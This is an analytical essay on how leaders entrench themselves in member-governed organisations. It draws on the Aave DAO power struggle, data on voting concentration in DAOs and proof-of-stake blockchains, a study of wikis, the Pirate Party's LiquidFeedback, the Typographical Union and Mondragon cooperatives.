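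A board that controls membership can change who votes on its removal. Suppose 60 of 100 members oppose the board. If it admits 30 supporters before the vote, its opponents make up only 46 percent of the 130 members. If it instead expels 21 opponents, the remaining 39 are outnumbered by the 40 other members. Lassalle's association expelled Vahlteich, who wanted to reform it.

Controlling money helps a board stay in power because it can reward supporters with contracts, and because people whose salaries depend on the board are slow to oppose it. But the most durable protection is probably owning assets that an election can't transfer. If the chair personally owns the association's name, website and mailing list, members can vote the chair out and be left with an association that has none of them.

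Most of these powers have an ordinary use, since somebody has to set the agenda, hold the lease and choose the meeting date. A date chosen carelessly may look the same as one chosen to gain an advantage, so it is hard to prove entrenchment from any single act, even where every vote is on record.

### The Aave dispute

Aave is a lending service on several blockchains, where users deposit tokens to earn interest or to borrow against them. Holders of the AAVE token govern it through a DAO. In early 2026, Aave held roughly $27 billion and brought in about $100 million a year. *Aave is Eating Itself* (Capozzalo and Omelchenko, 2026) describes Aave as a coalition of separate teams, all of which the DAO paid from its treasury.

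Aave Labs, BGD Labs and the Aave Chan Initiative (ACI) were all operators. Aave Labs, the company of Aave's co-founder Stani Kulechov, built the early versions, ran the website and was developing a new version, V4. BGD Labs improved and maintained V3, which earned the money. ACI, led by its founder Marc Zeller, coordinated governance and voted with tokens that other holders had delegated to it.

In 2025 Aave Labs asked the DAO to approve Horizon, a market for loans backed by tokenised versions of conventional financial assets. The proposal passed by 583,000 votes to 378,000. According to Zeller (2026), in *Aave Labs*, a single wallet with 333,000 delegated votes cast 57 percent of the winning side. Without those votes, Horizon would have lost by 250,000 to 378,000. Zeller connects the wallet to Aave's founders and says the founder's voting power got the founder's own project approved.

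Zeller was a rival contractor and had opposed Horizon. Anyone can check the tallies on the blockchain, but who controls each wallet has to be inferred. Labs's side answered Zeller on other grounds, and it is unclear whether Labs accepts his attribution of the 333,000 votes. In the thread *Aave Labs*, someone apparently replying for the company rejects his charge that Labs took credit for other people's work, and objects that ACI had itself claimed credit for all of the DAO's revenue. In *[ARFC ADDENDUM] Mandatory Disclosures and Conflict-of-Interest Voting Norms*, a participant writing in a personal capacity argues that employees who own shares in an ordinary company may vote those shares, even on matters that affect themselves.

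**Swap fees.** The open conflict began on 11 December 2025, when a delegate known as EzR3aL asked on the forum where the fees from swapping one token for another on Aave's website were going. For years, the referral income from these swaps had gone to the DAO. In mid-2025, Labs switched to a different swap provider and began to collect a fee of 0.15 to 0.25 percent for itself, or $15 to $25 on a $10,000 swap. The Block's *Marc Zeller's ACI to leave Aave in July amid growing governance tensions* (2026) reports that there was no vote or formal announcement beforehand. Zeller puts the total collected at about $5.5 million by February 2026.

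Labs, however, argues in Aave Labs' *[TEMP CHECK] Aave Will Win Framework* that the DAO's first governance decision had given token holders the fees from the lending protocol, while income from products such as the website paid for Labs's own work. That reading of who owned the money is defensible, but it doesn't explain why Labs made the change without telling the people who had been receiving it.

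**The brand vote.** The quarrel over fees drew attention to Labs' ownership of the Aave trademarks and control of the website. Boado (2025), in *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*, proposed moving the brand, domains and social media accounts to a legal body under the DAO's control. Ernesto Boado had co-founded BGD and was a former chief technology officer of Labs. While people were still discussing his proposal, Labs put it to a vote from 23 to 26 December. MEXC's *Aave Labs Accused of Breaking Trust After Unilateral Vote Push* (2025) reports that Labs had not notified Boado, who disowned the vote.

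The proposal failed, with 3.5 percent in favour, 55.3 percent against and 41.2 percent abstaining. Crypto News Navigator quotes Kulechov as saying that five days of discussion had been enough and that the vote complied with the DAO's procedures. A critic in the thread *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1* counted roughly 100 voters against and 1,100 who supported it or abstained, and took the abstentions as a refusal to endorse Labs. But even if everyone who abstained had voted yes, the proposal would have lost by about 805,000 votes to 995,000. A later vote might have brought out more supporters.

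Voting power was concentrated on both sides. According to Cryptopolitan, the top three voters held more than 58 percent of it. The largest had 27 percent and ACI, Zeller's firm, had 18.5 percent, so it took at least three voters to form a majority of the votes cast (a Nakamoto coefficient of 3). Zeller had criticised the system's concentration of voting power, but his own firm was one of its super-voters.

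**The disclosure rule.** Reformers next proposed that delegates reveal their voting addresses and abstain when they had a conflict of interest. The rule lost by about 689,000 votes to 604,000. Zeller traced 663,000 of the votes against it, or 96 percent, to wallets he links to Aave's founding team. If he is right, the holders whom the rule would have exposed defeated it. Similarly, in the committee of nine, the people who benefit from a threshold can use it to block attempts to change it. Without the disclosure rule, outsiders have to guess who owns a wallet, which makes Zeller's claim hard to confirm.

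On 12 February 2026, Labs offered to send all revenue from its Aave products to the DAO. In return, it asked for $25 million in stablecoins (tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar), $17.5 million in grants for launching new products, and 75,000 AAVE. The request totaled about $51 million at AAVE's price that month. In the same proposal, Labs asked the DAO to commit to V4 and to support a foundation that would hold the brand.

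An early reply in the thread *[TEMP CHECK] Aave Will Win Framework* called the revenue offer a victory for the DAO. Delegates then asked Labs to split the package into separate votes. A voter who values the revenue at 10 and considers the funding a waste of 6 will reject the funding alone but accept the two together. Labs replied that the parts depended on one another, since it could not give up its income without another way to pay its staff. That justifies tying the revenue to the funding, but it is a weaker reason for including V4.

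The commitment to V4 mattered to the other contractors because V3 development money had gone to BGD, while V4 money went to Labs. Under the original text, the DAO would pause new features for V3 and later adjust V3's settings to encourage users to move. Labs had criticized V3 for sixteen months, which Zeller interprets as a way to make Labs's own product unavoidable. Labs says that V4 can do everything V3 does and that running both systems indefinitely makes little sense. BGD announced its departure on 20 February. In its farewell post, which Zeller quotes, it blamed Labs's control over the brand, communications and voting power for imbalances that were "difficult to overcome."

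The package passed its first, non-binding vote on 28 February, with 52.58 percent in favour, 42 percent against and the rest abstaining. Zeller told The Block that about 233,000 of the 622,000 yes votes came from three groups of addresses linked to Labs, and that the package would have lost without them. The margin was 125,000 votes, and Zeller puts Kulechov's delegation, one of the three groups, at 111,000, so the claim depends on whether the other two groups really belonged to Labs.

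The result also depends on whose votes one excludes. ACI cast 166,200 votes against the same framework in a later vote, according to FinanceFeeds' *AAVE Price Surges After “Aave Will Win” Proposal Passes*. If it cast as many against the package in February, excluding both contractors' votes would leave the package ahead by roughly 387,000 to 331,000. ACI was not asking for the money, so its conflict of interest was smaller. Still, a result that changes depending on whom one excludes is weak evidence that a company overruled the community.

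On 3 March Zeller announced that ACI would wind down over four months. DL News' *Aave governance firm exits $27bn DeFi giant as protracted power struggle deepens* quotes him as saying that an independent contractor has no role where the largest budget recipient uses undisclosed votes on its own proposals. Kulechov thanked him and said Aave would operate as normal.

On 27 March, Labs published a revised proposal, Aave Labs' *[ARFC] Aave Will Win Framework*. It moved V4 and the details of the brand foundation to separate votes, promised quarterly spending reports, and spread the staff's 75,000 tokens over four years instead of two. The total in stablecoins was still $42.5 million. Labs also offered to take over about 40 functions from BGD and ACI, including the tools for submitting proposals, the internet names that control the DAO's voting space, and the security of the governance forum. The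 departure of these critics would therefore give Labs more control over the systems the DAO could use to remove it.

The tokens raised a version of Roberts's admissions problem because they would give recipients votes as well as income. The 75,000 AAVE equalled about 6 percent of the votes cast in February. Labs said the tokens were for employees' pay and promised not to vote with them, but employees who receive them would presumably be free to vote as they like.

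The departures also changed the choice delegates faced. One commenter who had hoped for a smaller budget decided to vote yes, mainly because someone had to take over the work BGD and ACI were leaving. Another proposed that the DAO hold the money in escrow until Labs had transferred the brand.

*Aave DAO Approves $25M Grant Despite Internal Pushback* (Oramas, 2026) reports that the first binding vote passed in April with about 75 percent support. It awarded Labs the $25 million and the 75,000 tokens. Chaos Labs, which had managed Aave's risk, also announced it was leaving. The larger majority may reflect the better terms, the loss of other contractors who could have done the work, or a real preference for Labs. As with the re-elected Italian deputies, the vote totals are consistent with all of these explanations.

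Labs had promised a first vote on an entity to hold the brand within 180 days of the framework's approval. Jones (2026), in *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property*, reports a plan for one on 6 October, close to that deadline. The article is labelled "No human review", so its details call for some caution. Under the plan, a Cayman Islands foundation without members would eventually hold the trademark, domains and code for the DAO. Creating the foundation would not transfer any of these assets, because each transfer would need a separate vote. Ten months after Boado's proposal, Labs still held the assets, and the DAO was considering a foundation that would start without them. If token holders choose the foundation's directors, the wallets that Zeller links to Labs will be able to vote on those appointments too.

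## How concentrated is power in systems that record every vote?

The largest voter in Aave's dispute over its brand cast 27 percent of the votes. In most other DAOs, the largest delegate holds more than 27 percent of the delegated votes.

### Fifty-two DAOs on one day

Madhwal and colleagues began with all 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a platform through which DAOs hold votes on a blockchain. More than half had never had a proposal, and many others were tests. Removing those and merging duplicates left 636 DAOs with a real, interchangeable token. The researchers kept the 54 whose token they could reliably match to market price data, and found usable data on delegates for 52. The figures are as of 5 October 2026.

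| Measure | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of votes | 41.6% | 45.0% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Five largest delegates' share | 88.7% | 79.6% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 97.8% | 88.3% | 39.3% | 100% |
| HHI | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| Nakamoto coefficient (half of votes) | 2 | 3.1 | 1 | 15 |

In the typical DAO, two delegates could form a majority, and everyone outside the top ten together holds about 2 percent of the votes. Concentration varies widely, though, and a few of these DAOs spread their votes fairly evenly.

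The percentages are shares of the delegated votes, and many tokens carry no vote because their holders never delegated them. If only a fifth of a DAO's tokens were delegated, a delegate with 42 percent of the votes would represent about 8 percent of the tokens. That delegate would have as much power in the DAO as if every token were delegated, but a much smaller mandate.

Most DAOs also set a *quorum*, the minimum number of votes that must be cast for a result to count. Madhwal and colleagues calculated how many delegates it takes to reach the quorum in 38 DAOs. In 24 of them (63 percent), the largest delegate can reach it alone. The share is almost the same, 14 of 23, among DAOs that had finished a proposal in the past year, so dormant projects don't explain the result. But the 38 exclude 11 DAOs whose quorum is higher than the total number of delegated votes, so nothing can pass there until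 more holders delegate. Including them, one delegate can reach the quorum in 24 of 49 DAOs, or about half.

Reaching the quorum doesn't win the vote, because other delegates can still vote no, though often they don't. In the median DAO, the number of accounts voting on a recent proposal was about 3 percent of the number of registered delegates. A delegate with 42 percent of the votes loses if all the other votes are cast the other way, but wins with 59 percent of the votes cast if only half of those other votes are cast.

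Madhwal and colleagues couldn't match accounts to people, so they can't tell whether the largest delegates are separate people or act together. They also tested whether bigger DAOs are less concentrated. Among 28 DAOs with actively traded tokens, those with a higher market value tended to have more delegates (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly). The correlation between market value and the HHI was only −0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. A sample this small would probably miss any correlation weaker than about 0.5, so size could still have a moderate effect. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a DAO with thousands of delegates has spread its power.

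None of this measures drift, because power can be concentrated from the start. A founder who has held 42 percent of the votes since the first day, for example, has not gained power over time.

### Ownership, delegation and intermediaries

Votes could be concentrated because a few people own most of the tokens, or because many small holders have delegated to the same people. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare the two. It examines 48 public, active DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum, using a snapshot of the ledger from 1 September 2025. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power.

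The researchers then compared the combined share of the ten largest delegated voters with that of the ten largest direct voters. In Gitcoin, a DAO that funds open-source software, the delegated share was 19.5 percentage points higher. The gap exceeded 5 points in about a fifth of the DAOs. It was negligible in roughly 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation, often because few holders had delegated. Delegation spread power out only in 0x, which runs a trading protocol. 0x is also the only one of these DAOs that lets a holder divide votes among several delegates, but one case isn't enough to show whether that rule was the cause.

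Pahari and colleagues conclude that delegation and other voting mechanisms "systematically reinforce centralization", but their numbers support a weaker claim about delegation. It adds a lot of concentration in a few DAOs and little in many others, where token ownership was already concentrated. Some of that inequality exists from the start, because DAOs set tokens aside for their treasury and staff. In 27 of the 48 DAOs, part of the supply was still in *vesting* contracts, which hold back a recipient's tokens until certain conditions are met. Those tokens should not carry votes yet, but in five DAOs some of them had been registered to vote anyway.

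Registration requirements also limit which tokens can vote. In 36 of the DAOs, holders must register an account before voting, and on average only 21 percent of eligible tokens are registered. Many of the rest are held at exchanges, where customers leave them for trading. In 2022 the exchange Binance registered to vote in the DAO of Uniswap, a trading protocol, but withdrew after an outcry, saying it had made a mistake. Lido, a staking service, requires no registration, and Binance is the largest holder of its token. Pahari and colleagues believe Binance holds enough to decide Lido's votes if it chose to.

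The most extreme concentration in the sample came from a rule that some DAOs use to protect themselves, which gives votes only to holders who *stake* their tokens, meaning that they lock them up for a time. The rule is meant to deter attackers who buy a large number of tokens, vote to empty the treasury and then sell the tokens. Of 28 DAO attacks in an earlier study, 10 worked by buying votes in this way. With staking, voters who damage the DAO can't sell their locked tokens before they lose value. None of the DAOs with staking in the sample had suffered an attack of this kind.

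Curve, another trading protocol, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to people who lock their tokens for four years. But holders dislike locking up their money, so a company or protocol such as Convex will do it for them. Convex takes the holder's tokens, locks them for the full four years, and hands back a substitute token that the holder can sell at any time. It keeps the votes and passes the profits on to the holder, minus a fee.

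Convex now has 53 percent of the votes in Curve and 46 percent in Frax. Of two similar services, StakeDAO has 57 percent in Angle and Aura has 65 percent in Balancer. An intermediary may poll its own token holders before it votes, so one account can represent several decision-makers. Still, a single intermediary has a majority in Curve, Angle and Balancer (a Nakamoto coefficient of 1). Holders gave these intermediaries their votes mainly to get a better return, so they had no need to compare the intermediaries' views on governance with anyone else's.

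### Solana over fifteen months

A series of snapshots can show whether concentration changes. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) followed the blockchain Solana from December 2024 to March 2026. Operators called *validators* each run part of the Solana network. It is a *proof-of-stake* system, so a validator's voting power depends on the tokens staked with it. Most token holders aren't validators, so they delegate their tokens to one and collect part of its rewards. Validators vote on which transactions are valid, not on budgets or policy. Validators that together hold more than a third of the stake can halt the network.

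Over the fifteen months, the number of active validators fell from 1,397 to 775 as hundreds of small ones left. The number needed to control a third of the stake, which is enough to stop the network, stayed at about 20. Those 20 went from 1.4 to 2.6 percent of all validators because the total shrank, not because control had broadened.

Those departures look like the fixed-cost problem that Kwon and colleagues described for blockchain rewards. Every Solana validator pays roughly the same for hardware and voting fees, but its income grows with its stake. At times up to 45 percent of validators ran at a loss, and 78 percent of those that left were unprofitable at the time. The price of Solana's token also fell by about 60 percent, which made the whole network less valuable, and Sokoto and colleagues accept that some of the departures may be a healthy response to that drop.

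Control over where the stake goes is even more concentrated. The number of accounts assigning stake rose from about 450,000 to 600,000 during the study, but between 10 and 17 of them controlled a third of the stake throughout. Many of the largest probably belong to exchanges and *staking pools*, which combine the tokens of many owners and choose validators for them, so the figure measures who decides and is weak evidence of who is rich. The number of people in control may be even smaller, because several accounts hold almost exactly five million tokens each, as if one owner had divided a larger sum.

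The Solana Foundation, one of these large allocators, has considerable power over which validators survive because of a program it runs to spread power among them. The program lends stake to new and small validators and covers their voting costs for a year. In a statistical model, approval by the program raised a typical validator's chance of gaining stake from 29 to 61 percent. About 71 percent of the validators that left had once received this support and became unprofitable after it ended.

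Token holders could discipline validators by moving their stake, and they do react to commission, the share of rewards a validator keeps. After a validator raises its commission, its chance of gaining stake in the next two days falls by 20 percentage points. Token holders also punish long outages. However, Sokoto and colleagues found 309 validators that switched between a commission of 0 and 100 percent, two of them more than 170 times each. At 100 percent, the people who lent the stake get none of the voting rewards. The researchers suspect that these validators attract stake with the low rate and then profit from holders who don't notice the change. If so, the validators are exploiting inattention as the models of rational inattention predict, even though the changes are visible on a public ledger.

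### Cardano's departing delegates

Cardano, another proof-of-stake blockchain, lets holders of its token, ada, delegate their votes on treasury spending and rule changes to representatives known as DReps. According to DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Analytics*, 847 DReps held votes in late November 2026. Across the twelve most recent decisions, it typically took six of them to cast half of the votes. Power is less concentrated there than in the median DAO, but it is still concentrated in both.

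Nearly two-thirds of all delegated votes on Cardano are assigned to a standing option called "always abstain" rather than to a representative. The likely reason is that holders can't withdraw their staking rewards until they delegate their vote, and abstaining requires no research. The requirement has led to a lot of delegation but not much participation. Only 196 delegated representatives (DReps) voted in the two months before mid-November, the fewest since January 2025.

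Delegates who don't vote can affect a result more than those who vote no. DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time* describes a small funding request that 129 DReps supported and five opposed. Treasury payments need 67 percent of the DReps' voting power, counting those who don't vote, and this one reached 65.2 percent, leaving it short by about 80 million ada of voting power. Any delegate who didn't vote and held that much could have passed it, and so could enough smaller ones together.

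Some of the largest delegates had far more. Yoroi, a wallet app for storing ada, was the second-largest DRep, and EMURGO, a company that invests in Cardano projects, was the eighth. A list of accounts would count them as two, though they are not independent, since EMURGO (2025) describes its group as supporting Yoroi's work as a delegate. Yoroi may have become so large because of a feature announced in EMURGO's *Delegating Your Vote Just Got Easier* (2025), which let people delegate to Yoroi with one click inside the wallet where they already kept their ada.

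In October 2026, EMURGO and Yoroi both said they would step down as delegates (DReps) on 30 November. DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November* puts their combined votes in mid-November at 601 million ada, about 11 percent of all ada delegated to DReps. It also cites a 28 October report by the news site TokenPost that EMURGO had asked the constituents of both to choose another delegate before 30 November.

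Few did so quickly. EMURGO's votes had dropped from 301 million to 212 million ada in a five-day period just before that report, which suggests that one or a few large holders moved. Over the next two weeks it lost less than 1 percent more. Yoroi lost about 4 percent between mid-October and mid-November. Constituents still had two weeks left, and some may have been waiting for the deadline. But most of the votes had stayed where they were, even though constituents had a very clear reason to reconsider their delegation.

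It is unconfirmed whether the two delegates left. From 20 to 25 November, DRepTalk still described the departure as a plan, and TokenPost had reported that the date might be extended in special circumstances. If they left and nobody moved their remaining votes, those votes would stop counting, and every other delegate's share would rise by about an eighth.

A delegate who volunteers to leave fits poorly with a strict reading of Michels. Yoroi had apparently been shrinking too, since an undated profile, CardanoCube's *About Yoroi W₳llet*, gives it 724 million ada, compared with 390 million in mid-November. But when one super-voter leaves, another may take its place. While EMURGO was losing votes, a DRep called Phil UPLC went from 81 million to 231 million ada and became the fifth largest. The public totals don't show whether these were the same votes.

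### Wikis as they grow

The best-known direct test of drift is Shaw and Hill's *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), which studied wikis, websites that their readers write and edit together. It used the complete editing records of wikis hosted by Wikia, a company whose sites mostly covered subjects such as games and television. Shaw and Hill selected the 1 percent of 76,473 wikis with the most contributors, then removed those with damaged records, leaving 683. The data cover 33 million edits from 2004 to April 2010, grouped into 146,858 weekly observations.

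Wikis are a fair place to look for an exception to Michels's law. A wiki can have as many *administrators* as it likes, at no cost. These are the users who can delete pages and block other people, and so the closest thing a wiki has to officials. Shaw and Hill asked whether three things happened as more people joined:

- The wiki became less likely to appoint a new administrator in a given week.
- Administrators made more of the edits to pages about the wiki's own rules and policies.
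- Administrators more often *reverted*, or completely undid, the edits of experienced contributors.

The last measure is meant to capture leaders imposing their own goals. To leave out vandals, Shaw and Hill counted only contributors with at least five accepted edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone.

All three changed as Michels would predict. Each time the number of contributors doubled, the odds of appointing an administrator fell by about 14 percent, other things being equal. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, had appointed no administrators since late 2005, although its membership grew steadily until 2010.

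The other two effects are tiny. Shaw and Hill write that a 1 percent increase in contributors goes with a 3 percent increase in administrators' policy edits and a 5 percent increase in reverts, but their coefficients, 0.025 and 0.045, imply increases about a hundred times smaller. Even doubling the number of contributors would raise policy edits by only about 2 percent and reverts by about 3 percent. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that for a typical wiki the change amounts to fractions of an edit per week, and that members might not experience it as a shift to oligarchy.

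The result for appointments is larger but needs careful reading because it assumes that everything else stays the same. The model counts everyone who has ever contributed, including people who left years ago, and compares wikis with equal numbers of pages, administrators and weekly edits. But growing wikis usually become busier too. If contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all double, the same coefficients put the odds of a new appointment about 10 percent *higher*. That is still far fewer appointments per contributor, so administrators become a smaller share of contributors even though wikis keep appointing new ones.

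The study also does not measure whether members could remove an administrator or tried to, so it is weak evidence of entrenchment, though it is good evidence that formal authority does not keep up with growth in membership.

Shaw and Hill were answering Piotr Konieczny, who traced the development of Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. Both results could be right, since Konieczny studied a single policy on an unusually large wiki, while Shaw and Hill reported an average over hundreds of smaller ones.

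Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on newer wikis. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2015) examined fifteen years of links between Wikipedia's rules and guidelines, and found that early features persisted and sometimes grew stronger. The researchers consider this consistent with the iron law, but also with accounts in which Wikipedia gradually decentralised. Rules can outlast the people who wrote them, so their persistence doesn't show that the same people kept power. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of four Wikipedias in closely related languages, cites Shaw and Hill as showing that most such projects become oligarchic over time. Shaw and Hill showed only an average tendency, and noted that some of their wikis looked robustly democratic.

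### What super-voters did with their votes

In a wiki or a DAO it is hard to separate power that people gained from power they started with. The German Pirate Party is a cleaner case, because every member began with one vote. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis et al., 2015) analyses data from the party's online voting system, LiquidFeedback, from August 2010 to November 2013, covering 13,836 users and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals. Members could delegate their vote on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue, and take it back at any time. The voting results guided the party's programme but mainly served as a survey of members' opinions.

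Super-voters did emerge. Most users received no delegations, while 38 had more than 100 at some point. To find out how much this mattered, Kling and colleagues distinguished *potential power*, the ability to decide a vote, from *exercised power*, which a voter has when the result would have been different without them.

Suppose a super-voter has 100 votes, 150 other people have one vote each, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. If 120 of the others vote yes, the proposal would pass without her, but she could block it by voting no, which would reduce its support to 48 percent. If she votes yes, she doesn't change the result, so her power remains potential. If only 90 of the others vote yes, the proposal would fail without her, so she exercises her power by voting yes, which raises its support to 76 percent.

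Kling and colleagues found that powerful users reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. When the researchers removed all delegated votes, 84.9 percent of the outcomes stayed the same. They conclude that powerful users used their power wisely, perhaps because members chose them with care, their votes were public, and anyone could withdraw a delegation immediately.

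The figures also fit a less generous interpretation. Pirate Party members approved most of what reached a vote. Suppose the other voters would pass two-thirds of proposals, and a super-voter approves three-quarters at random, regardless of how others vote. She would reverse the result about 42 percent of the time, by blocking a quarter of the proposals that would have passed and passing three-quarters of those that would have failed. The observed rate of one-third is lower, but not by enough to demonstrate restraint. If about one outcome in seven depended on delegation, its effect was not negligible for a party writing its programme.

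Super-voters also seem to have disagreed on a large share of questions with the members who delegated to them. Before a delegation, a member and the chosen super-voter had voted the same way 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two users picked at random. Super-voters therefore had plenty of room to follow their own views.

The delegations members received became more concentrated over the period, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Mutual delegation, in which two members delegate to each other on different subjects, became rarer, and a larger share of delegations went one way, from ordinary members to super-voters. Kling and colleagues warn that there is no reason to assume the super-voters' behaviour would have remained stable. After a party congress in 2011, members were already arguing about whether a system with super-voters was democratic, and many stopped using it.

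## Which organisations have stayed democratic, and why?

A law of oligarchy has to hold for every organisation, so one large organisation that stayed democratic would refute it. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman thought they had found one in the International Typographical Union (ITU), which represented typesetters at newspapers and printing firms in the United States and Canada. Their book, *Union Democracy* (1956), is probably the best-known reply to Michels. Lipset (1988) called the ITU of the early 1950s the most democratic labour organisation in North America.

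### The printers' two parties

Members of the International Typographical Union (ITU) elected their national officers directly, and two permanent parties, the Progressives and the Independents, competed for the posts. Incumbents sometimes lost. Charles Howard, for example, lost the presidency in 1924, won it back in 1926 and lost it again in 1938. By contrast, in the German Social Democratic Party, which Robert Michels studied, most delegates thought it improper even to cross a leader's name off the ballot.

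A standing opposition makes most steps in removing an incumbent easier, because it already has contacts, funds and people who have held office. It also has a reason to watch the incumbent that ordinary members lack. The club members who wouldn't pay for an inquiry might well have paid if it could also have put them in charge. Party competition has limits, because two parties can quietly agree to protect a privilege both expect to enjoy.

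Lipset, Trow and Coleman attributed the parties' survival partly to the union's locals, which were older than the national organisation and still ran much of their own business. A party that lost nationally could govern a large local and prepare its next candidates there. Printers also spent an unusual amount of time together. Many worked nights, when their neighbours were asleep, and they ran their own clubs and sports teams, where they could discuss union politics without relying on the officers' newspaper.

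Officers also earned only a little more than the members. If a printer makes 100 and the president makes 120, a defeated president gives up a sixth of his income when he goes back to the shop. A president who made 300 would give up two-thirds, and would have much more reason to try to stay in office.

### What a single union can prove

The researchers surveyed members of the New York local by sampling whole shops instead of individuals. They interviewed 434 ordinary members, along with shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties. Sampling by shop let them compare printers with similar backgrounds who worked in very different surroundings, such as large and small shops. Lipset recalls that the differences were large and consistent despite the small sample, which suggested to him that the social setting had a strong effect.

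But all 434 men belonged to the same union and lived under the same two-party system, so comparing them can show why some printers took more part in union politics than others, but not why the printers had two parties when most unions had one. Answering that would take a set of unions that differed in pay, local autonomy or social life. The researchers also chose the ITU because it was democratic, so they would not have studied a union with the same night shifts and modest salaries but a permanent president. Some of the causes may even be effects of the two-party system, since a party looking for votes has good reason to keep a printers' club going.

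AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, a summary of the book, lists six groups of factors, from the history of the trade to the union's own laws. It notes that the book's analysis consists almost entirely of comparisons between two variables at a time. The analysis therefore cannot show how much each factor contributed. The book insists that no single cause explains why the ITU stayed democratic. That may well be true, but six groups of factors from one union give little guidance to someone designing an organisation.

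Computers took over typesetting in the decades after the book appeared, and the shrinking ITU merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1987. This doesn't support Michels's theory, since new technology destroyed the trade. But the printers' night shifts and clubs disappeared with the trade, and no other union could have copied them by changing its statute.

A 1959 American law, as OnLabor describes it, requires secret-ballot elections for union officials and gives every member an enforceable right to vote, nominate candidates, run for office and speak. Yet according to ZNetwork's *No Union Democracy, No Union Revitalization*, a single party, the Administration Caucus, controlled the United Auto Workers for more than seventy years, most of them under that law. After the union settled a criminal complaint with the Department of Justice in 2020, 64 percent of those voting in a referendum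 approved direct elections for top officers, and members then voted the caucus out of power.

The auto workers' case suggests that a right to run for office achieves little when members can't vote directly for the posts that matter. However, the vote also followed a corruption scandal, and a reform caucus had organised to contest it, so the new election rule doesn't fully explain the result. Dimick, in *Revitalizing Union Democracy*, gives more weight to the law, arguing that oligarchy in American unions depends on the country's labour-relations rules. If so, unions elsewhere should drift toward oligarchy less, or at least differently, which a comparison across countries could test.

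### Why a successful cooperative stops admitting members

A worker cooperative is a firm whose workers own it and elect its management, usually with one vote each. Beatrice Potter argued in 1891, and later with her husband Sidney Webb, that few such firms survive and that those that do become what the Webbs called "associations of capitalists." Researchers now call this the *degeneration thesis*. *Is There Life After Degeneration?* (Bretos, Errasti and Marcuello, 2019) distinguishes three forms. In constitutional degeneration, the firm hires workers without making them members. In organisational degeneration, managers take over decisions from members. In goal degeneration, profit and growth crowd out the firm's social aims.

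The economist Avner Ben-Ner showed in 1984 how the constitutional form can happen without anyone seizing power. Suppose a cooperative of 20 worker-members has 1,000 a year left after paying all costs except labour. Each member gets 50, while the going wage for the same work is 40. Now one member retires. If the others admit a new member, they still get 50 each. If they hire someone at 40 instead, the 19 remaining members share 960 and get about 50.5 each.

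In general, with m members and the rest of the 20 workers on wages, each member earns

40 + 200/m

This comes to 60 when ten members are left, 80 when there are five, and 240 for a sole owner. The incentive also grows as membership shrinks. The first replacement is worth about 0.5 to each remaining member, but when only ten are left, the next is worth 2.2. Nobody loses a job or a membership, and only those who gain from the policy can vote on it.

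The calculation reverses if the firm does badly. With earnings of 700, the surplus becomes a loss of 100, and members would rather have more partners to share the loss. So successful cooperatives degenerate and unsuccessful ones close, as the Webbs had claimed.

The mechanism assumes that members care only about their own pay and that a newcomer joins for free. In the example, choosing a new member over a hired worker costs the other 19 a total of 10 a year. If the newcomer paid 10 a year for her membership, the others would have no financial reason to refuse her. But she would then take home 40, the same as a hired worker, and gain only a vote and perhaps a safer job. A lower fee would make joining more attractive but give the existing members a financial reason to refuse her, so fees alone probably won't keep a very profitable cooperative open to new members.

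### Mondragon

Mondragon, a network of cooperatives based in the Basque Country, is the most closely studied case. It began in 1956, when five young workers founded a factory that became the appliance maker Fagor Electrodomésticos. The cooperatives grew quickly, and until the 1980s the workers of the Basque firms they bought became members. From the early 1990s, to compete with multinationals, they bought larger firms in Spain and abroad and kept them as ordinary subsidiaries, whose workers have no share in ownership or profits. Non-members rose from 14 percent of Mondragon's workforce in 1991 to 70.5 percent in 2007.

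Ben-Ner's incentive only partly explains this, because Mondragon diluted its membership more through acquisitions than through retirements. Some managers told Bretos and colleagues that many countries have no suitable law for cooperatives. Others worried that foreign plants, if given votes, might decide to leave, endangering the Basque jobs that the expansion was meant to protect. Their worry resembles that of the founders of Roberts's club, who turned away newcomers because of how they would later vote.

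Researchers have interviewed members at three of the industrial groups. In a 2010 survey at one plant of Fagor Ederlan, a car-parts maker, only 7 percent of members knew exactly what Mondragon's cooperative principles were, and 23 percent of workers rated their own participation in the company at 1 out of 10. Many members valued the cooperative mainly for job security. These findings are consistent with Michels's theory, though Bretos and colleagues found no cooperative in which managers had taken complete control.

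Fagor Electrodomésticos went bankrupt in 2013. It had paid €165 million for the French manufacturer Brandt in 2005, not long before demand for appliances collapsed. The members' elected bodies had formally taken the major decisions, but these had become too complex for most members' business knowledge, management informed members poorly, and many had stopped paying attention. Bretos and colleagues blame the bankruptcy on market conditions and treat these weaknesses in governance as additional problems. The network then offered the firm's nearly 1,900 members early retirement or work at other cooperatives. The firm's many other employees were not members and had no such claim.

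Mondragon also tried to reverse the drift. In 2003 its congress, with representatives from all the cooperatives, acknowledged a general decline in democratic control and agreed to aim for at least 30 percent worker ownership in subsidiaries. In 2008 Ederlan turned a subsidiary in Tafalla, Navarre, into a cooperative. Grassroots Economic Organizing reports that 485 of its 688 workers, or about 70 percent, were member-owners by 2014. A few other Spanish subsidiaries followed.

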